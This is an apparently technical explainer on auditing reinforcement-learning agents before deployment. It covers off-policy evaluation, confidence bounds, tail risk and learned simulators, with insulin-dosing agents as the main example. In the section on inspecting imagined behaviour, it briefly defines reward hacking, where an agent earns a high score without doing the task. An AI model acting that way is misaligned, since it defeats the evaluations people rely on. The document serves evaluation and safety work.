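# Auditing agents before deployment with learned reward and dynamics models

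## What does an audit before deployment have to estimate?

Auditing an agent before deployment means estimating how well and how safely it will perform in a setting where it has not yet acted. An agent here is any program that takes a series of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next. It might set a drug dose every hour, pick the next video for a viewer, move a robot arm or operate other software. The auditor usually has records of what earlier decision-makers did, and may also have a model of the environment trained on such records. The measure of success or harm is often a trained model too.

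Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained an agent called GLUCOSE to recommend an insulin dose for each hour of the first day after heart surgery. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which is associated with infections and kidney injury, while too much causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can disturb the heart rhythm, damage the brain or kill. The direct way to measure how often GLUCOSE overdoses patients is to let it treat them and count, but those overdoses are the harm that the audit should prevent. Training by trial and error has the same problem, and *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (2026) warns that an agent learning this way may prescribe enough insulin to put someone in hospital.

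Desman and colleagues worked from hospital records, with 5,228 patients for training, 920 for testing and 649 from a separate multi-hospital database. They call for a silent deployment first, in which the agent runs alongside current practice without influencing care, and then a clinical trial.

### States, actions, rewards and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes an agent that observes a state, selects an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. For GLUCOSE, the state consists of more than 70 features of the patient, such as recent glucose readings and ventilator use. The action is the number of insulin units to give, capped at 10 per hour. The researchers wrote the reward formula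 by hand. The reward is highest, at +0.2, when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL. It falls on either side of that range and is −1 below 70 and at 220 or above. A small additional penalty grows with the square of the dose.

The value of a policy π is the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

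Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $H$ is the number of steps. The expectation averages over the patients who might arrive, any randomness in the policy, and how each patient responds. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. Desman and colleagues chose 0.67, which they describe as an effective horizon of three hours, because glucose changes fast and a longer horizon would blur the effect of each dose. That choice is sensible for training, but an auditor may want a different value, because with γ = 0.67 a harm that appears twelve hours after the dose has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

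The target policy is the policy under audit, here GLUCOSE. The behaviour policy is the one whose past decisions fill the records, here the treating clinicians. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from data that a different policy produced. It is appealing because it doesn't require deploying the target policy (*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The reliability of the estimate depends on coverage, the degree to which the records contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. The clinicians gave exactly the dose that GLUCOSE recommended 27.3% of the time in the test data and 20.3% of the time in the multi-hospital data.

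### Two routes to an estimate

An auditor cannot evaluate the agent just by replaying it over the records. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) explains that search and recommendation logs hold a reward only for the action that the behaviour policy took. Likewise, if the clinician gave four units of insulin and the agent would have given one, the chart does not show what the patient's glucose would have been after one unit.

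Reweighting keeps the real outcomes but changes how much each one counts. Histories in which the clinicians acted as the agent would have get more weight, and the rest get less. *PERRY* (2025) sets out the basic version, in which a history's weight is the product, over all steps, of the logged action's probability under the target policy (the agent's) divided by its probability under the behaviour policy (the clinicians'). The estimate uses only outcomes that occurred, but few histories may resemble what the agent would do.

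The alternative is to build a substitute for the environment. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes estimating from the data how states follow one another and what reward each step brings, then simulating the target policy and averaging the results. The dynamics model is the part that predicts the next state, and a rollout is a simulated run in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a patient model from the records of 12,981 people in hospital with type 2 diabetes and trained an insulin-dosing agent inside it. Up to seven steps (one day) ahead, the model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, and the target range is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. A rollout can try doses that no clinician gave, but its results are then only as good as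 the model's predictions for those doses, and errors can build up from step to step.

Desman and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a function from the logs to predict the total future reward of each state and action under the target policy. It needs no importance weights or simulated patients, but it too has to extrapolate where there are few records.

A learned reward is a score fitted to human judgements, demonstrations or proxy measurements, or one that a grader model assigns. When an auditor reweights logs, the learned reward fills in scores that the records lack, such as whether a recorded conversation helped the user, so it scores events that really happened. In a rollout, it scores states that the dynamics model generated, some of which may look unlike anything a person ever labelled. GLUCOSE did not need a learned reward, but the patient model of Wang and colleagues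 predicts reward along with glucose. Its predicted reward totals correlated with the share of glucose readings in the target range, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in internal test data and 0.73 in external data. Those correlations were measured on treatments that physicians had given, so they are weaker evidence about doses that only the agent would choose.

### A ranking, a value and the probability of a disaster

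The accuracy an audit needs depends on what the auditor has to deliver. Ranking candidate policies requires the least accuracy. Tang and Wiens, in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), argue that when estimates are used to select a policy in healthcare, they only have to correlate well with true performance, not match it. They score estimators by rank correlation and by regret, the difference in true value between the best candidate and the one with the highest estimate.

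An estimator can rank policies perfectly and still mislead about safety. Suppose three policies have true values of −1.3, −0.9 and −0.4, and the estimator adds 1.3 to each. The order is right, but the worst policy appears to break even. That is why *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that deployment might still call for an absolute measure, to assess its cost and danger. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an estimator with zero absolute error would also rank policies perfectly.

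GLUCOSE went through both stages. The researchers trained 200 models and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on the internal test set. On that same set, they estimated its value at 0.0 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.06) and the clinicians' at −1.29. In the multi-hospital data, the estimates were −0.63 for the model and −1.02 for the clinicians, so the model's advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. Differences in hospitals and patients may account for much of the drop. But selecting the best of 200 models by noisy estimates also tends to inflate the winner's estimated value on the data used for selection, and this bias matters much more when estimating an absolute value than when drawing up a shortlist.

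The probability of a rare, severe harm is even harder to estimate, because an average can hide it. GLUCOSE's reward is −1 both at a glucose of 69 mg/dL, which is a mild low, and at 30, which is an emergency. Even an exact estimate of value under this reward cannot distinguish a policy that causes mild lows from one that causes emergencies. An audit could also miss a tenfold rise in dangerous episodes. Turning an ideal hour into a hypoglycaemic one lowers the reward by 1.2. If such hours went from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the discounted value would fall by roughly 0.03, which is about half the distance from GLUCOSE's estimate to either end of its interval.

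One remedy is to look at the whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward of a single run. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) suggests, for safety-critical uses, scoring policies by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over some worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 5%. Another remedy is to define a separate reward that equals 1 if the severe harm occurs during the run and 0 otherwise. Its undiscounted value is the probability of harm, so the same estimators apply, but they must be more precise. An error of 0.01 is acceptable for an average score between 0 and 1 but far too large when checking that a probability is no more than 0.001.

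Even real trials provide little information at this level. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 149 hospital patients between senior physicians and a system developed from the work of Wang and colleagues. Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia over five days, but the AI group had only 75 patients, so this result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4% per patient. Physicians also reviewed every recommendation and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the system together with its supervisors.

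### Chance and ignorance

Two patients with the same chart can respond differently to the same dose. This is chance within a run, and it would remain even if the auditor knew the environment perfectly. Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the true reward and dynamics that comes from limited data. With few records of a given dose in a given kind of patient, several models fit the data equally well but predict different outcomes. Papers use different names for these two kinds of uncertainty. *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) contrasts inherent with external uncertainty, while *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) links the two to the terms aleatoric (chance) and epistemic (ignorance), which are common in work on neural networks.

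If $G$ is the return of one run and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward and dynamics, the total variance splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid\theta]\big)$$

The first term on the right-hand side of the equation is the variation due to chance, averaged over the models that remain plausible. The second is how much the policy's value varies across those models. Running a million rollouts in one learned model estimates the policy's value under that model precisely but does not reduce the second term. GLUCOSE learns a distribution of outcomes for each dose, which Desman and colleagues consider a strength because patients vary. That distribution describes chance, and it can be narrow even where scarce data make it wrong.

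For rare harms, the estimated risk can depend mostly on disagreement between the models. For example, ten models might fit the records equally well, with nine giving a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe overdose and one giving a 1 in 20 chance. An auditor who happens to simulate in one of the nine would report 1 in 10,000, while averaging over all ten gives about 1 in 200.

Uncertainty about a model's parameters also biases the value estimate. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (2007), Mannor, Simester and colleagues derived approximations for the bias and variance of values computed from estimated parameters, and checked them on the customer records of a mail-order catalogue firm. The bias arises because value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. For example, a process that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability $p$ has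 value $1/(1-0.95p)$ when γ = 0.95. At $p$ = 0.90 the value is 6.9. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the average value is 7.7, although the average $p$ is still 0.90. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the main terms of these approximations can be computed from the data alone and used to form confidence intervals around the estimated value. More recent work, such as *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), studies the variance in value induced by a distribution over possible dynamics, and extends the theory to rewards learned alongside the dynamics.

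### Inspecting imagined behaviour

Learning both models also lets people see what the agent might do before it does it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an early system of this kind. ReQueST trains a dynamics model on data from random behaviour, generates imagined behaviours, asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and fits a reward model to the labels. To choose which behaviours to show, it searches for ones on which several copies of the reward model disagree, ones with very high or very low predicted reward, and ones unlike anything labelled so far. If a behaviour has a high predicted reward but a person can see that it is bad, the reward model is open to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task.

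In a two-dimensional navigation task, the resulting reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap, while agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that the comparison methods, which could get labels only for states already visited, would rarely encounter the trap. Simulated users provided the labels using the true reward.

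In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and used a first-person 3D game about collecting apples near a cliff edge. Contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the game to supply data for the dynamics model, and another 10 drawing curves that rated video clips generated by the model moment by moment. In the cliff version, unsafe events were 3 to 20 times rarer than with a standard learning algorithm, and those that occurred during training were all slips by the contractors. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard algorithm collected all three after falling off the edge more than 900 times. Rahtz and colleagues note that without a simulator there might be no way to estimate an agent's safety without risking an accident, and they hope that learned simulators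 can fill the gap. Their safety figures, like those of Reddy and colleagues, come from running the finished agent in the actual game. The results show that inspection helped to produce a safer agent, but not that the learned models could have predicted its accident rate.

The method also needs people to recognise danger, and it works best when they can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the harder case of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where safe situations differ only slightly from those in which the cup breaks.

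Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, changed how people supply the behaviours and the judgements. In their system, DROPJ, a person drives a car, and sometimes crashes it, inside the learned simulator for about five minutes in total. ReQueST needed about four hours of computation to generate the clips for its best model in the same game. The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. Preferences based on safety get more weight in training the reward model. The car left the road significantly less often than with preferences alone, but it drove more slowly.

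Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ only on car-racing games, and the data for the simulator included some deliberately unsafe driving. A hospital could not collect the equivalent data. Two people reviewed 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them, in some cases because the simulator's images made no sense. DROPJ did only slightly worse when 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road were corrupted, but its safety advantage fell sharply once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

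## What can logs of another policy tell us?

Off-policy evaluation has to correct for the fact that a different policy chose the logged actions. An auditor can reweight the logged outcomes, train a function on the logs to predict the target policy's future reward, or use one method to correct the other.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the logs hold $n$ runs, and run $i$ has return $G_i$. Importance sampling multiplies each return by a weight and takes the average:

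$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the target policy and $b$ is the behaviour policy, so the weight is how many times more likely the run would have been under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. The probability of a run also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but the probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies and cancel. The auditor therefore needs no model of the patient or user. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated sets of logs it would average to the true value.

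This holds only if the auditor knows $b$, $b$ gives some probability to everything the target policy might do, and the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Even then, the estimate can vary widely from one set of logs to the next. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) notes that this variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps.

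Two changes reduce it. The step-wise version weights the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average, so it cannot fall outside the range of returns in the logs. It has lower variance but is biased when the logs are small, and the bias disappears as they grow.

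### How many runs the logs are worth

Suppose the logging policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, and the target policy chooses A 90% of the time. Each A in a logged run multiplies its weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A run of ten As therefore has a weight of about 357. Roughly 10 of 10,000 ten-step logged runs will contain only As, and they carry about 35% of the total weight, because the target policy would choose A ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

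The effective sample size is the number of runs of the target policy itself that would give about the same precision as the weighted logs:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

The approximation relies on the weights averaging 1. In the example, each step multiplies $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ by 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

| Steps | Largest possible weight | $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ | Effective runs from 10,000 |
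|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 6,098 |
| 5 | 19 | 11.9 | 843 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 127,482 | 19,810 | 0.5 |

At 20 steps, the target policy would choose A at least 18 times in two-thirds of its runs. A set of 10,000 logged runs would contain about two such runs on average, and 13% of such sets would contain none. The auditor may not notice, because the formula with sums can never give less than 1. It would give about 8 instead of 0.5 on a typical set of logs, which lacks the runs with the largest weights. The average weight is a better warning sign here, since it would be around 0.64 when it should be 1.

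Effective sample size is only a rough guide because it ignores the rewards. But it is easy to compute, and the quantity it depends on, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, also appears in formal error bounds, such as the one in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018).

The problem is worse for a policy that picks only one action in each state, because a single disagreement with the logged actions gives a run zero weight. If GLUCOSE's 27.3% agreement with the clinicians' doses were independent from hour to hour, about one patient in 50 would match for three hours, and almost none for a whole day.

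### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), the method behind GLUCOSE's estimates, avoids these products by learning $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the target policy's expected future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. This function equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the target policy would do next, which turns the problem into a series of regressions:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_i\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_k(s'_i,a')\Big)^2$$

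The sum runs over logged transitions, $s'_i$ is the next state in transition $i$, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the learner can represent, such as neural networks of a given size. Starting from $Q_0=0$, the first regression predicts one step of reward, the second predicts two steps, and so on. The auditor then averages the final function over starting states, weighting actions by the target policy's probabilities.

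FQE does not require knowing $b$, but it does require enough data on the states and actions the target policy reaches, and $\mathcal F$ must contain the true $Q^\pi$ (realisability). The usual guarantees also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the update to any function in $\mathcal F$ gives another function in $\mathcal F$, at least approximately. When these conditions fail, the estimate is biased, and Jiang and Li point out that this kind of bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

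Without completeness, FQE can go badly wrong even when the functions it can choose from include the correct one. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) describes a seven-state problem in which the logs spend 5% of their time in a state where the target policy would spend 79%. A single parameter could represent the true values exactly, yet each round of regression multiplied the error by 2.1, because the regression fitted the states common in the logs at the expense of the one the target policy visits most. In a second problem, with 10,000 transitions, FQE's typical error was about 42,000, while another method using the same set of functions was off by 0.025. Both problems were built to expose this weakness, so they are only weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

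### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with a learned $\hat Q$ and uses importance weights to correct its mistakes. Jiang and Li work backwards through each logged run. If $D_t$ is the estimate from step $t$ onwards, $\rho_t=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/b(a_t\mid s_t)$ and $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$, then

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad D_H=0$$

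The bracket is the difference between what happened and what $\hat Q$ predicted. The correction averages zero if the prediction is right, and it removes the bias if the prediction is wrong but the weights are right. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that the estimates are good if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policies are known. The auditor should fit $\hat Q$ on different runs from those used for the correction. One can also split the data in two, use each half to correct a function fitted on the other, and average the results.

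Jiang and Li tested their estimator on 5,000 runs of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Each run consisted of up to 100 random actions. The estimator was more accurate than ordinary and weighted importance sampling for all four target policies. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling was equally accurate for two of the four.

The remaining weakness is variance, because a good $\hat Q$ removes the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions but not the noise from the environment. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can avoid the environment's noise if the auditor assumes nothing about how the state summarises the past. In the 50/50 example, with equal randomness in every history, the estimator's variance still includes the chance variation after the tenth action multiplied by about 141, even if $\hat Q$ is perfect.

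Estimates can be much more accurate if we assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the error of the basic doubly robust method can still grow exponentially with the horizon, while marginalised methods can reduce this to polynomial growth. These methods replace the product of ratios with a single ratio, which is how often the target policy would reach a state and action divided by how often they occur in the logs. If earlier actions had no lasting effect in the example, that ratio would be 1.8 or 0.2 at every step, and 10,000 runs would give an effective sample size of about 6,100 at any horizon. In real problems, the ratio has to be learned too.

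None of these methods corrects errors in the reward. If a grader scored the logged runs, even a perfect off-policy estimate measures only the grader's average score.

### What the logs leave out

If clinicians never give more than six units of insulin and the agent sometimes gives eight, no weighting of the logs can show what eight units would have done. Ordinary importance sampling counts the missing runs as if their return were zero. For GLUCOSE that would bias the estimate upward, because the clinicians' estimated value was well below zero. Weighted importance sampling treats the missing runs as if they resembled the others, and FQE extrapolates. The average weight again helps detect the gap, because its expected value is the share of the target policy's behaviour that the logs cover.

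Steier's rules of thumb compare how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the logs. If the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second is below about 30, he considers the data reasonable for learning a new policy. Between 30 and 100, he advises caution and a check by off-policy evaluation. Above 100, he advises against deployment until there is more data. These cut-offs are not derived from a theorem.

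The behaviour policy may also be unknown. A hospital chart records the dose but not the probability that the clinician would have chosen it, so the auditor has to estimate $b$ from the same records. Small errors in this estimate compound with each step. If the true probability of the logged action is 0.5 at each step and the auditor's estimate is 0.45, the weight is too large by a factor of 2.9 after ten steps and 8.2 after twenty. Software can avoid this by logging the probability of each action when it acts.

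Unmeasured confounding is harder to deal with. Suppose half of all patients are frail, but their charts don't show it. A high dose harms 9% of frail patients and 1% of the others, so a policy that gives everyone the high dose would harm 5%. Clinicians notice frailty and give the high dose to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the rest, so only 2.6% of the high-dose patients in the records are harmed. Because the records don't include frailty, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of getting the high dose. Importance sampling therefore gives each high-dose patient a weight of 2 and estimates that the policy would harm 2.6%. The effective sample size looks adequate, and adding records would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

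Sensitivity analysis bounds how wrong the estimate could be if hidden factors had a limited influence. A common version assumes that knowing the hidden factor would change the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ. In the example, the odds of a high dose are 1 to 1 according to the chart, 4 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, so Γ = 4. The correct weights then lie between 1.25 and 5, and the harm rate lies between 1.6% and 6.5%, a range that includes the true 5%. Steier advises trusting the estimate if such a range is narrow and collecting better data if it is wide.

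Γ cannot be determined from the logs, so it has to come from people who know how the decisions were made. Even mild confounding matters over many steps. With even odds and Γ = 1.2 at each of ten steps, a run's correct weight could be anywhere from 0.42 to 2.6 times the calculated one. Steier also describes methods that use proxies for the hidden factor to produce valid but wider intervals. This kind of confounding does not arise when the behaviour policy is a program and the log contains all its inputs, which is a large advantage of software logs over clinical records.

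### Lower bounds with a stated confidence

An auditor usually cares more about whether a policy could perform below some minimum than about the best estimate of its performance. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced a method for computing a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return. The method treats each weighted return $w_iG_i$ as a random draw whose mean is that expected return, and applies an inequality that limits how far the average of the draws is likely to be from the mean.

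Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest of these. If the weighted returns span a range of width $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is no more than

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the ten-step example with returns between 0 and 1, $c$ is 357. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.8, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 94 million runs. Inequalities that also use the observed variance give narrower margins. One of them, the empirical Bernstein bound, gives a margin of about 0.6 in the example, which is still too wide to be of much use. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses this bound to set upper and lower limits on a policy's performance without running it.

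Thomas and colleagues used an inequality designed for the skewed distribution of importance-weighted returns, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says that such methods can still need "prohibitively large amounts of data" and rules them out where data are scarce, as in robotics. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the logged runs and recomputes the estimate, needs about a tenth as much data. However, its confidence level is only approximate, and it cannot resample runs missing from the logs, so in the 20-step example it could produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. For problems with a single decision, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020), by Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, built a lower bound around the weighted estimator and got tighter intervals than its main competitors.

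In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues turned the bound into a decision rule. The user picks a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. Jiang and Li tried a similar but approximate rule on mountain car, using the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error. To check its safety, they tested it on candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 runs, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as the importance sampling version, and with good candidates it accepted better policies.

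Testing many candidates on the same logs requires a smaller δ for each. For 200 candidates, the number trained for GLUCOSE, dividing δ by 200 makes the Hoeffding margin about 56% wider. This increase is small compared with the effect of a long horizon. The stated confidence still depends on all the conditions for importance sampling, including the absence of hidden confounders.

### Estimating the worst runs

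All of this concerns averages. Multiplying returns by weights corrects the mean but not the rest of the distribution, as *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) explains. A run with a return of 1 and a weight of 357 becomes a value of 357, which no real run could produce. The remedy is to leave the returns alone and weight how often they occur:

$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le x\}$$

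This estimates the probability that the target policy's return is $x$ or less. The auditor can use the full curve to find the median, the cut-off for the worst 5% of runs, or the CVaR (the average return below that cut-off). *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* also puts confidence bounds around the whole curve, so the bounds hold for all of these measures at once.

Estimating a tail takes more data than estimating a mean because only a small part of the sample falls in the tail. In the ten-step example, fewer than four of the 71 effective runs fall in the worst 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a severe harm has a probability below 0.001, an auditor would need about 3,000 runs of the target policy without a single case. By the effective-sample-size formula, that is equivalent to roughly 420,000 logged runs. The auditor may need more if careful clinicians rarely took the harmful action, because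 the few harmful runs in the logs would then carry the largest weights.

A model can reduce the variance here too, but it has to predict the distribution of future returns, not just their average. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) introduced the first doubly robust estimator of this distribution. It found that the gaps in performance between types of estimator are larger for risk-averse measures than for the mean, so the choice of estimator matters more when the auditor is concerned about disasters. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that even direct testing can take many rollouts to estimate CVaR accurately. Their method concentrates new queries on the parts of a process that affect the tail most, so it requires access to the process as well as old logs.

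### Newer estimators

Van der Laan and Kallus proposed fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE) to learn the single ratio that marginalised methods use. It first gives every logged transition a weight of 1. In each round, it works out where the weighted transitions would lead if the target policy chose the next action, mixes in the starting states, and fits a new ratio to the result. In theory, each round shrinks the error by the factor γ, as long as the learner can represent the true ratio. FORE doesn't require Bellman completeness or the behaviour policy's probabilities.

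In van der Laan and Kallus's test with 10,000 transitions, reweighting rewards directly with the learned ratio gave a typical error of 0.43. Using the ratio to choose which states FQE fits most closely reduced the error to 0.05, compared with 42,000 for plain FQE and 0.025 for the best competing method. They warn that the ratio may be at least as hard to learn as the value function when the target policy is nearly deterministic or the logs barely overlap with it.

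Their treatment of missing coverage is especially useful for an audit. A variant of FORE follows the target policy only until it reaches a state and action that the logs do not cover. Let $m$ be the share of the target policy's discounted time that comes before this point, and $V_{\mathrm{stop}}$ the reward collected by then, scaled so that values are average rewards per step. If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then

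$$V_{\mathrm{stop}}+r_{\min}(1-m)\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_{\mathrm{stop}}+r_{\max}(1-m)$$

With $m$ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, missing coverage alone puts the bounds 0.05 apart. That may be fine for an average score, but it is far too wide for a harm that should occur less than once in a thousand steps. In simulations with gaps in the logs, the variant's median error in $V_{\mathrm{stop}}$ was 0.007, compared with 0.315 for standard FORE, which was not designed to estimate this quantity. The variant has to learn where coverage ends, so in practice errors in learning this also affect the bounds.

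In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a neural network, InCOPE, on thousands of synthetic decision problems whose true policy values they could compute. Given the logs of a new problem and a target policy, the network predicts the policy's value without further training. They tested it on four kinds of small problem, including a sepsis simulator built from intensive-care data. On the simulator, with 24 to 160 logged patients, InCOPE's average error was 0.065, compared with 0.199 for weighted importance sampling and 0.467 for FQE. Every method had to estimate the behaviour policy from the logs.

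Much of that accuracy comes from the synthetic training problems. When Yu and colleagues retrained the network without any information from the logs, its error on the sepsis task rose only from 0.072 to 0.093. Randomising the rewards in the training problems raised its error on a tumour-treatment task from 0.66 to 3.83. An auditor who relies on such a network is therefore partly assuming that the new hospital resembles the synthetic problems. The network also returns a single estimate without an uncertainty interval.

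Developers could also train agents to be easier to evaluate. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* changes the training objective to

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(V^\pi(s)-\hat V(s))^2\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\hat V$ is an evaluator's prediction and β sets how much evaluation error counts. The evaluator watches the agent in a few short scenarios, like an examiner in a driving test, and predicts its value in the full environment. With a fixed evaluator, raising β can never increase the expected return of the best policy, and in experiments returns fell. Training the evaluator along with the agent removed most of that cost. On three simulated robot tasks, the agents' returns were within about 5% of normal or slightly above. The evaluator's error was 4.2 on one task, where the best standard method had 5.3, and 13.9 on another, where the best had 35.3. On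 the third, the doubly robust method did slightly better.

This has two drawbacks as evidence before deployment. First, training used millions of steps in the deployment environment, but an audit should happen before the agent runs there. A developer could train in a simulator instead, but the evaluator would then learn the simulator's errors. Second, the agent and its evaluator learned together, so an outside auditor would still want a separate check that the two agree for the right reasons.

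### Off-policy evaluation as a deployment gate

Steier calls off-policy evaluation "a natural deployment gate". The interval estimated for the new policy's value supports deployment only if it is narrow and lies entirely above the behaviour policy's value. He argues that evaluating a policy is strictly easier than finding a good one, because the logs need to cover only the states and actions that the evaluated policy reaches.

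Evaluation can still require an impractical amount of data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, considered problems in which the value of every policy is a linear function of $d$ known features, and the logs cover those features as evenly as possible. In ordinary prediction, these conditions are enough for accurate estimates from a modest amount of data. For a policy that acts over $H$ steps, they proved that every algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples in the worst case to estimate the policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features and ten steps, that is about ten billion samples. Their examples have only two actions and a small number of states. Evaluation is difficult because small errors in rewards or transitions grow at each step.

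*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that shortening the horizon does not always keep the data requirement small. Its examples last three steps, use two features and have stronger coverage, but the data required still grow with the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. Bellman completeness is one condition that avoids this problem for evaluation when coverage is good. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proved that completeness is not sufficient for the harder task of learning a policy when the logs cover only the best policy's path.

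These are worst cases, and a real hospital or website need not resemble them. Wang, Foster and Kakade also say that evaluation is feasible when the target policy is close to the behaviour policy, or under much stronger assumptions about the function class. An auditor can measure the distance between policies, at least when the behaviour probabilities are known. Completeness is much harder to verify, so the choice of estimator affects which mistakes a gate will make. When their conditions hold, importance-sampling bounds mostly fail by being too wide and blocking good policies. An interval around an FQE estimate can be narrow but wrong, which can let a bad policy through.

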